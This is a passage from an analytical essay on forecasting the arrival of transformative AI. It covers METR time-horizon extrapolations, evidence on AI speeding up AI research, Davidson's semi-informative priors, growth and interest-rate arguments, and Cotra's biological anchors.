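| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months: mid-2029 | 58 months: autumn 2031 |

If the present horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. The choice of target matters far more, and there is very little evidence to base it on. In the forecast published with *AI 2027*, one forecaster set the target for a superhuman coder at about six working weeks and Lifland set it at ten working years. Both are 80% horizons, which are shorter than the 50% horizons in the table, but this does not affect the gap between them, which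 is more than six doublings, or about two years at the recent pace and three and a half at the slower one.

The table gives dates for reaching a score on METR's tasks, not for transformative AI. A forecaster has to add the time between reaching that score and having AI that can do the work, and then the time companies take to put it to use. They could also subtract some time if AI makes the doublings come faster.

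### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, builds its model around that last possibility. In the model, more effective compute makes AI better at writing code and at research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Human and AI researchers use computer time to run experiments and develop better algorithms, which raise effective compute and improve the AI again.

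But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows progress. Suppose one doubling of efficiency makes research go three times as fast. If the next doubling requires twice as much research, it will take only two-thirds as long as the last one. If it requires four times as much, it will take a third longer, and progress will slow even though AI is speeding up research more than before. The model's forecasts depend heavily on which case is closer to the truth.

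The main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

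Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. AI isn't making larger training runs arrive any sooner, so better algorithms must supply all the extra progress, and they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computer time matter about equally in finding better algorithms, researchers' labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost.

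The agreement between ten and twelve is less reassuring than it looks, because the first figure depends on an assumed balance between labour and computer time, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured a smaller speed-up, though it compared two generations of models rather than work with and without AI. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result. The gain over working without AI is presumably larger.

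To forecast from METR's finding, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median run, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later, because this made the acceleration look less steep. They compared this with several simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, but one based on how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work gave mid-2028.

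#### Criticisms of the model, and the replies

In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold by November. Either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong, and keeping only the rare runs that match the new figure does not fix the model. Lifland and colleagues accept that it was wrong somewhere, and they considered possible explanations but reached no firm conclusion. Their best defence is that the simpler extrapolations still mostly reach the milestone in 2027, even though they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

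But those extrapolations aren't fully independent of the model, because several rely on data from the same company over the same year. The public also can't check much of that data, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's conclusions convincing and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. That is relevant to how fast ideas get harder to find, but a year of faster progress is a short time in which to notice that effect.

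An older criticism of the version published with *AI 2027* is that the shape of a curve it used guaranteed an early date whatever the data. That version gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, because $4.5 / 0.1 = 45$. This is true whether the AI can at first manage only one-second tasks or tasks of 15 minutes.

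The forecasters chose such a curve because they thought an AI at least as capable as people should manage tasks of any length that people can, so its horizon must rise sharply at some point. That is a fair reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't support 10% in particular or show that the acceleration has begun. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and later treated the 10% as uncertain.

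### From test tasks to paid work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting.

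This is strong evidence that the gains go beyond programming tests. If the odds of success kept multiplying at the same rate, the score would pass 90% around the end of summer 2027. But this extrapolation uses only two data points, and the second depends on which model is chosen. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The index also suggests that METR's horizons should be shortened when applied to a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues reported that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. With a 40-hour horizon and $b$ at 1, METR's curve gives a success rate of nearly 80% on projects of that length. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models credited with a horizon of about a week, succeeded on 21% of the index's projects. Some shortfall is unsurprising because freelance projects include design and video as well as code. METR expects horizons to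 differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A forecaster who relied on the index would have missed this 17-point difference in the quality of the work.

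The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The abilities involved are close to what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, and its forecast depends on them improving very quickly. It is unclear how fast they will improve, because trial-and-error training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

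OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The first figure implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on the company's real research, against about a week on METR's tasks. Using three hours in the formula puts a one-month horizon between August 2028 and early 2030, instead of between mid-2027 and early 2028. This assumes that horizons on real work double as fast as those on tests.

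*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons estimated from benchmarks don't match OpenAI's measurements on its own research. Naam converted benchmark scores into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. He also found that the internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

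Some of the gap at 80% may come from the tasks rather than the AI. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as stated, even a flawless worker would complete no more than 80% of them, however short they were. OpenAI's two figures are consistent with this. Success falls only from 80% on 12-minute tasks to about 50% on three-hour tasks, so something other than length must explain many of the failures. Another possible answer to Naam is that Anthropic is well ahead of the other two companies, but it hasn't published comparable data. Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust dates read straight off METR's chart. They are weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because they cover only a few months.

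### Signs that such an extrapolation is failing

The horizon trend is the easiest to check. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach about 160 hours by the end of June 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 87 hours at the slower pace since 2019. If the best models are still below 87 hours by then, even the long-run trend will have been too fast. Before concluding this, the forecaster has to rule out a fault in the test, because scores also flatten when a test runs out of hard tasks, as METR's did in spring 2026. In that case, the trend may still be intact.

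Trouble with compute would show up earlier. Cancelled data centres, long waits for power or investors pulling out would slow the growth of training compute a year or more before the effect on new models became clear. A forecaster who had assumed fourfold growth could then recalculate the date.

A widening gap between performance on tests and performance in paid work would be more serious, because the tests would no longer track the ability being forecast. For example, Remote Labor Index scores might level off while benchmark scores keep climbing, or several more generations of models might still be unable to design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. Time horizons would still have lengthened, but that would no longer be a good reason to expect transformative AI soon.

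The assumption that AI speeds up AI research will be tested soonest. If companies still need people to choose and interpret their experiments at the end of 2027, nearly all of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations will have been wrong. If Anthropic's progress has also slowed towards its earlier rate, AI is probably not speeding up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forecasters should then go back to assuming a constant or lengthening doubling time.

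## Getting a date without assuming any method

A forecaster who distrusts every trend in language models can still estimate a date for AGI from much less evidence. Researchers set out to build AGI in 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020, 64 years later. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only that the effort has failed so far, and how many researchers and how much compute went into it each year. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

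### Laplace's rule of succession

He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last $N$ days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, and that this unknown chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then $(N+1)/(N+2)$. This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

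For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial up to 2020 failed. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$, or 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is the product of the chances of failing in each one, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81}\approx 80\%$$

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

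Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in 1956, the first year of research, and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. This high starting probability also makes the figure for 2036 too high, since the failures so far are then the only reason for doubt. The early predictions also depend on what counts as a trial. If each trial lasts one month instead of one year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

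### Semi-informative priors

A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at particular evidence, in this case everything about how AI works and how good it has become. Davidson calls his priors semi-informative because they include some common knowledge about research that Laplace's rule leaves out. A forecaster using them has to choose four inputs.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, while Davidson's central value is 1/300.

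The number of virtual successes (Laplace's imaginary success, now adjustable) controls how quickly failures reduce that chance. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the annual chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too much, because 50 failures are not very surprising if each year had a 1% chance. With ten, it falls only to 1/105. He prefers values between a half and one.

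The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the choice makes little difference. Starting in 2000 gives a 4.8% chance by 2036, and starting in 1945 gives 4.1%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would add nearly 7,000 failures if every year counted equally. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, weighting each year by its technological progress leaves only 139 trials before 1956 and a 3.1% chance by 2036.

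The last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a year, a given increase in research effort or a given increase in compute.

If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after $n$ failures is $1/(N+n/v)$. With one virtual success, the same cancelling as before gives a simple formula:

$$P(\text{no AGI in the next } k \text{ years}) = \frac{n+b}{n+b+k}, \qquad b=\frac{1}{\text{first-trial probability}}-1$$

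Here $b$ is also the median wait for AGI, in years, as estimated at the start. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI by 2255. For the 16 years after 2020, $n$ is 64 and $b$ is 299, so the chance of no AGI is 363/379, and the chance of AGI is 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer of the method, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability, which would have led to a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

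The table repeats the calculation from the end of 2026, after 70 failures, on the assumption that nobody has built AGI.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | By 2100, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

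The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes almost entirely from having ten years left until 2036 instead of sixteen, rather than from six more years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years of failure have reduced the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. This method therefore gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long. To reach a very low probability, people who make that argument have to believe that AGI looked extremely hard before anyone tried.

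The failed trials lower even optimistic forecasts. If trials are yearly and start in 1956, with one virtual success, the chance of success by 2036 is at most about 12.5%, however high the first-trial probability.

### How Davidson chose 1/300

The first-trial probability matters so much that most of the method's information has to come from reference classes. Davidson used four, including some that favour a high probability and some that favour a low one.

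He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples of major advances took a median of 75 years, which would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76. Because the list contains only successes and AGI may be unusually ambitious, he took 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He thought it unreasonable to go below 1/3000, which would mean about a 3% chance of success in a century of effort.

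Davidson sets an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI by looking at how often technology has transformed work and society. He counts two such changes, the farming and industrial revolutions, and assumes that they are more likely in years when technology advances faster. That puts the chance of another one at no more than about 1/130 a year, and the chance of AGI in particular has to be lower.

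Davidson uses his third class to check the method itself. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive within ten years. If similar reasoning predicted that many would arrive, the first-trial probability would be too high, so he keeps it below 1/100. The class with the best data, notable mathematical conjectures, is the least relevant. The research group AI Impacts found that such a conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year.

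Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. That alone widens the 2.6% in the table to a range of about 1% to nearly 6%. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would probably lower the number. Davidson proposed collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well the method would have predicted them. His report doesn't include this test, though applying the formula from 1965 and 1984 partly substitutes for it.

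### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year in which a field doubles in size probably does more to bring AGI closer than a year in which it doesn't grow. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the method, Davidson therefore counts one trial for every 4% increase in the total research effort so far. He uses percentages because research usually has diminishing returns, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years should help about as much as going from 100 to 200.

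American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so a typical field gets one trial a year. The number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year, which gives AI about two and a half trials a year. AI therefore had about 160 failed trials by 2020 and would have about 40 more trials by 2036. The formula then gives $40/(299+160+40)$, or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. AI's growth rate is uncertain, with estimates from different sources ranging from 3% to 21%.

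For compute, Davidson assumes that a 1% increase in research effort is worth a 5% increase in the size of the largest training run, so a trial is an increase of about 20% in that size. The ratio comes from an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, researchers cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. If the largest run in 2036 costs \$100 million, this version gives about a 7% chance of AGI by then. If it costs \$100 billion, the chance is 12–13%. Davidson also tried three versions based on estimates of computation in the brain or in evolution. These gave higher figures, and he averaged all four versions to get 15%.

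#### Is the compute version still technology-agnostic?

Counting researchers passes the substitution procedure, because any method of building AGI would need research, but counting compute fails when the method is expert systems. Davidson says that the compute version assumes the "specific hypothesis" that larger training runs drive progress. He also concedes that the image-recognition study is not strictly the kind of evidence his report allows, and that the brain estimates depart somewhat from the report's spirit. The compute version is best treated as a mixed argument. Averaging only his central figures for years and researchers gives a 6% probability of AGI by 2036.

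Compute has also grown much faster than in his cautious scenario. With \$100 million of spending and his assumed fall in prices, the largest run in 2036 would use about $6.5\times10^{26}$ operations. At the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated, starting from GPT-3, developers would have passed that level around 2025. Growth that fast also means seven or eight trials each year. If it continues, the first of his compute versions gives about a 1.3% chance of AGI in 2027, compared with 0.27% when a trial is a year, and this large difference comes from a premise about how AI works.

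For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then reduced the weight of the versions under which AGI was expected by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1–18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5–35%). He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, using his 2021 assumptions about researchers and compute.

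### Reviewers, light bulbs and the "first trial"

One academic who reviewed the report called it the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. His main complaint was that a single probability does not show how little anyone knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias are both given a 50% chance of heads, yet a cautious person might treat them differently.

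Davidson replied with an example. Suppose that investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Four out of five equally credible estimates put AGI far away. Investing then has an expected payoff of 0.6, so someone maximizing expected payoff would not invest. But the greatest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who wants to limit their worst regret would invest. A forecaster whose client has that aim should report the range of 1–18% as prominently as the 8%.

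In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained about the report's presentation. He wrote that good mathematical papers state their assumptions and conclusions in the introduction, but in others readers have to dig for key assumptions scattered throughout.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a forum copy of Epoch AI's explainer, raised a more basic objection. He thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to draw conclusions about all later trials from its probability of success. He argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and materials exist. Another commenter cited Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb and could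 have succeeded on the first day if he had happened to start with carbonized cotton. The first commenter answered that Edison came late in the process, after others had worked on an electric light for most of a century, whereas ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without making one.

The critic seems right about the history, since a constant chance per trial describes Edison's search for a filament fairly well but the whole century poorly. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but replies that the framework doesn't need literal trials. A forecaster can instead treat the formula as a probability distribution over how much effort AGI might take, with the probability spread thinly over a very wide range. Davidson expects that any other reasonable distribution with the same chance of success in the first 100 years would change the figure for 2036 by less than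 a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

He tested the point with models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. With the 100-year chance held the same, requiring two achievements raised the figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because probability moves from the early years to later ones.

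These models do not specify how many achievements remain, and there could be just one. If a forecaster knew that three independent achievements remained and gave each the 20% chance from Laplace's rule, the chance of reaching all three by 2036 would be only 0.8%. The reviewer who would not bet on the conclusions similarly worried that each breakthrough would require new inputs.

The larger problem, as with the seventy-year argument, is that the method ignores how good AI has become. In 2021, Davidson listed this omission as a reason his near-term probabilities might be too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. By the end of 2026, it is probably a reason to think they are too low. He also warned that the method is of little use when people can measure progress towards a goal and extrapolate it. Forecasters disagree about whether time horizons measure such progress, but anyone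 who gives them some credence has reason to treat 2.6% as a starting point and expect a higher final estimate.

### Extrapolating the growth of the world economy

World output grew by a small fraction of 1% a year for most of history and now grows by about 3%. If that acceleration is a lasting pattern, the economy may speed up again, and AI is an obvious candidate for the cause. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The idea behind it is that a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger still. Without the shocks, the core of such a model is:

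$$\frac{dY}{dt}=aY^{1+B}$$

Here $Y$ is output, and $a$ and $B$ are constants. If $B$ is zero, the economy grows at a steady percentage rate. If $B$ is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a definite date, much as in the accelerating time-horizon curve published with *AI 2027*. Roodman's median estimate for that date was 2047. He did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

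However, the acceleration appears to have stopped around 1970. On the smooth curve, the time left before output becomes infinite is $1/(Bg)$, where $g$ is the current growth rate. If $B$ is 0.5, for illustration, growth would already have to be nearly 10% a year for output to become infinite in 2047. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund projected 3.2% growth for that year, which would put the date about 62 years away, in the late 2080s. Random shocks could explain part of the shortfall, but its persistence for half a century makes a change in the mechanism more likely.

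A plausible change is that people now have fewer children as they get richer, so extra output no longer brings extra inventors. AI that did research could restore the link, since companies can spend extra output on more AI. But the economy would then accelerate when such AI arrived, so forecasters would need to know the arrival date to extrapolate growth and could not use the extrapolation to predict it.

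Hanson sees the same history as a few sudden jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided it into eras of hunting, farming and industry. In each era the economy grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before, and the era lasted until the economy had grown a few hundredfold. At one doubling every fifteen years, that much growth takes roughly 120 to 135 years. He tentatively concluded that a still faster era might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting about a decade sometime in "the next few centuries", after which the economy may double every few months.

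Two past transitions are very little to base a date on, and the older data are poor. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of output before modern times are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. The choice of period can also reverse the conclusion. Davidson notes that American income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that growth will speed up, while models fitted to much longer periods predict that it will this century. Growth history is a fair reason not to dismiss transformative AI as unprecedented, but it is a weaker source of dates than Davidson's method, in which the most important guess is at least explicit.

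### Reading investors' expectations from interest rates

Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that bond markets were not expecting transformative AI within about 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Their argument uses a standard relationship from economics:

$$r=\rho+\theta g+\delta$$

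The real (after-inflation) interest rate $r$ depends on how impatient people are ($\rho$), how fast they expect their consumption to grow ($g$), how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer ($\theta$), and the annual chance that everyone dies ($\delta$). With $\rho$ at 1%, $\theta$ at 1, expected growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10% instead, it would be 11%. A 5% annual risk of extinction would add five percentage points. But long-term real rates were low in early 2023.

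A forecaster can turn this into a rough probability. Suppose a bond pays out in $T$ years, and the money would be worth almost nothing to its owner if transformative AI came first, because the owner would be either extremely rich or dead. If the chance that transformative AI comes first is $P$, the bond is worth $1-P$ times as much today, and its annual yield rises by about $-\ln(1-P)/T$. A 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years should add about 2.3 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 90% chance should add about 7.7.

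The yield on 30-year inflation-protected American bonds rose from about 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.5% in late 2025. If AI explained the whole increase, investors would have raised their probability of transformative AI by the mid-2050s from zero to about 26%. But heavier government borrowing or ordinary investment in data centres could also explain much of it. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI, so the calculation can rule out near-certainty among investors but not a moderate probability.

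In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes, good and bad, as less likely. The result covers only a few releases, all before the rapid progress of 2026.

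The main objection to the interest-rate argument is that investors may be wrong and that nobody has much reason to correct them. A trader who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 can bet on higher rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree before then, and the winnings are worthless if AI kills everyone. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish challenged people with early forecasts to place that bet or reconsider.

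Real interest rates could also stay low even if many savers expected transformative AI soon. The formula assumes that everyone shares in faster growth, but people who expect to lose their wages to AI have a reason to save more now, which pushes rates down.

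## Getting a date from computing power and the brain

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation. Some forecasters therefore estimate how many operations a brain performs, project when developers will be able to afford that many, and assume that suitable programs will follow. This argument is only partly technology-agnostic, because the estimate for the brain holds however AI is built, but the assumption about programs holds only for methods that can use more computation.

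### Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how many operations a second a computer would need to do the job of the retina, then scaled the figure up to the whole brain and got ten trillion. If hardware kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a \$10 million supercomputer would be that fast before 2010 and a \$1,000 personal computer by 2030. The price would therefore fall ten-thousandfold in about twenty years, halving every 18 months.

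The hardware arrived early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed for roughly \$5 million in 2003, and the PlayStation 5, a \$500 games console, reached it in 2020. But no machine was close to human intelligence in 2010, and people disagree about whether Moravec had predicted that one would be.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats Moravec's projection as a failed forecast of human-level AI for 2010. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the surrounding text suggests a forecast more like "between 2010 and 2030", with a wide margin of error. Another reader pointed to a passage about "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and concluded that the 40 years referred to computing power on a personal computer. He also found that Moravec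 expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

The later dates seem better supported, because Moravec's sentence applies 2010 only to the speed of a very expensive machine. On that reading, his forecast still looks reasonable after almost forty years. But his figure was for running a human-level program, and with deep learning a developer must first train it. The \$1,000 computer he projected would need about a thousand years to train GPT-3.

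Moravec's forecast also depended on hardware continuing to get cheaper for four decades. Kurzweil claimed that progress carries on from one technology to the next, in which case such a trend would not depend on any one kind of hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he traced the falling price of computation through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that the brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second and expected \$1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023.

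Kurzweil's history is a fair reason not to assume that computation will stop getting cheaper when today's chips reach their limits. It is not evidence about software, because a change of hardware is different from a change in how AI is built. His estimate of the brain's computing power is also 2,000 times Moravec's. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, that difference alone shifts the forecast date by about 16 years.

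### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, moved the question from running a human-level program to training one. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she modeled when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She warned readers that many of her numbers were still changing.

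The model's four inputs are the training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much developers will spend on a single training run.

Cotra estimated the first input from several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The table gives their medians and weights as Epoch AI reports them in a 2022 explainer.

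| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network as active as a brain, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
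| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 12 days to 32 years per lesson | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' brains have performed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all these anchors are far too low.

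The "horizon" here is not METR's time horizon. It is the amount of experience a model needs before the training procedure can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is about a second. For one that learns to run a company from the company's results, it might be years. The training compute for a brain-sized network is then:

$$C = F \times D \times H$$

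$F$ is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, which Cotra set close to the brain's. $D$ is the number of lessons it needs, which she calculated from its number of parameters and a scaling law. $H$ is the horizon in seconds. She considered values from one second to a billion seconds, and called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed about $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because machines are usually much less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lifetime anchor also implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing system, had already used enough computation to be transformative.

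For the other inputs, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost \$1 billion, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. The inputs together gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled that these results were close to her overall view in 2020, which was a median of about 2050 and roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

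#### Which inputs depend on deep learning

If another method replaced language models, the estimate of how much computation the brain does, the falling price of computation, and the limit on spending would all still hold. The spending limit would hold because Cotra based it on projects such as the Manhattan Project, not on anything about AI.

The three horizon anchors depend on deep learning because they assume that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of parameters to computation as the neural networks of 2020, and would need as many training examples as those networks' scaling laws imply. The genome anchor uses the same scaling laws, so anchors with 75% of the weight depend on deep learning. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on it, because the estimate comes mainly from image-recognition networks. Even the lifetime and evolution anchors, which look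 independent of the method, require a forecaster to assume that a developer's computation achieves about as much as a brain's or natural selection's.

Cotra thought her model gave too low a probability of transformative AI by later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found a route that did not rely on scaling up the methods of 2020. Karnofsky defends the model on similar grounds in *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but values the model as a way to bound the date. If brute-force training would be enough by some year, a cleverer method can only bring the date forward. The model is therefore more useful for arguing with someone who is sure AI is a century away than for choosing between 2035 and 2050.

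### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky rejects forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because machines and brains use energy in very different ways. They also use computation in very different ways, so matching the brain's operations is no better a guide. The better AGI's builders understand intelligence, the less computation they need, so they might need anything from a modest computer to an enormous one. Since nobody knows the algorithm, forecasters cannot infer its computing requirements from the brain.

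The analogy is a good objection to Moravec's simple version. It is less persuasive against Cotra because AI has long improved as researchers used more computation, and she based much of her estimate on measured scaling laws. Her figures for how efficient machines are compared with brains are more open to criticism. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422* (Alexander, 2026), noticed that many of them came from comparing things like dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, yet Cotra used them to describe the algorithms of 2020 in particular.

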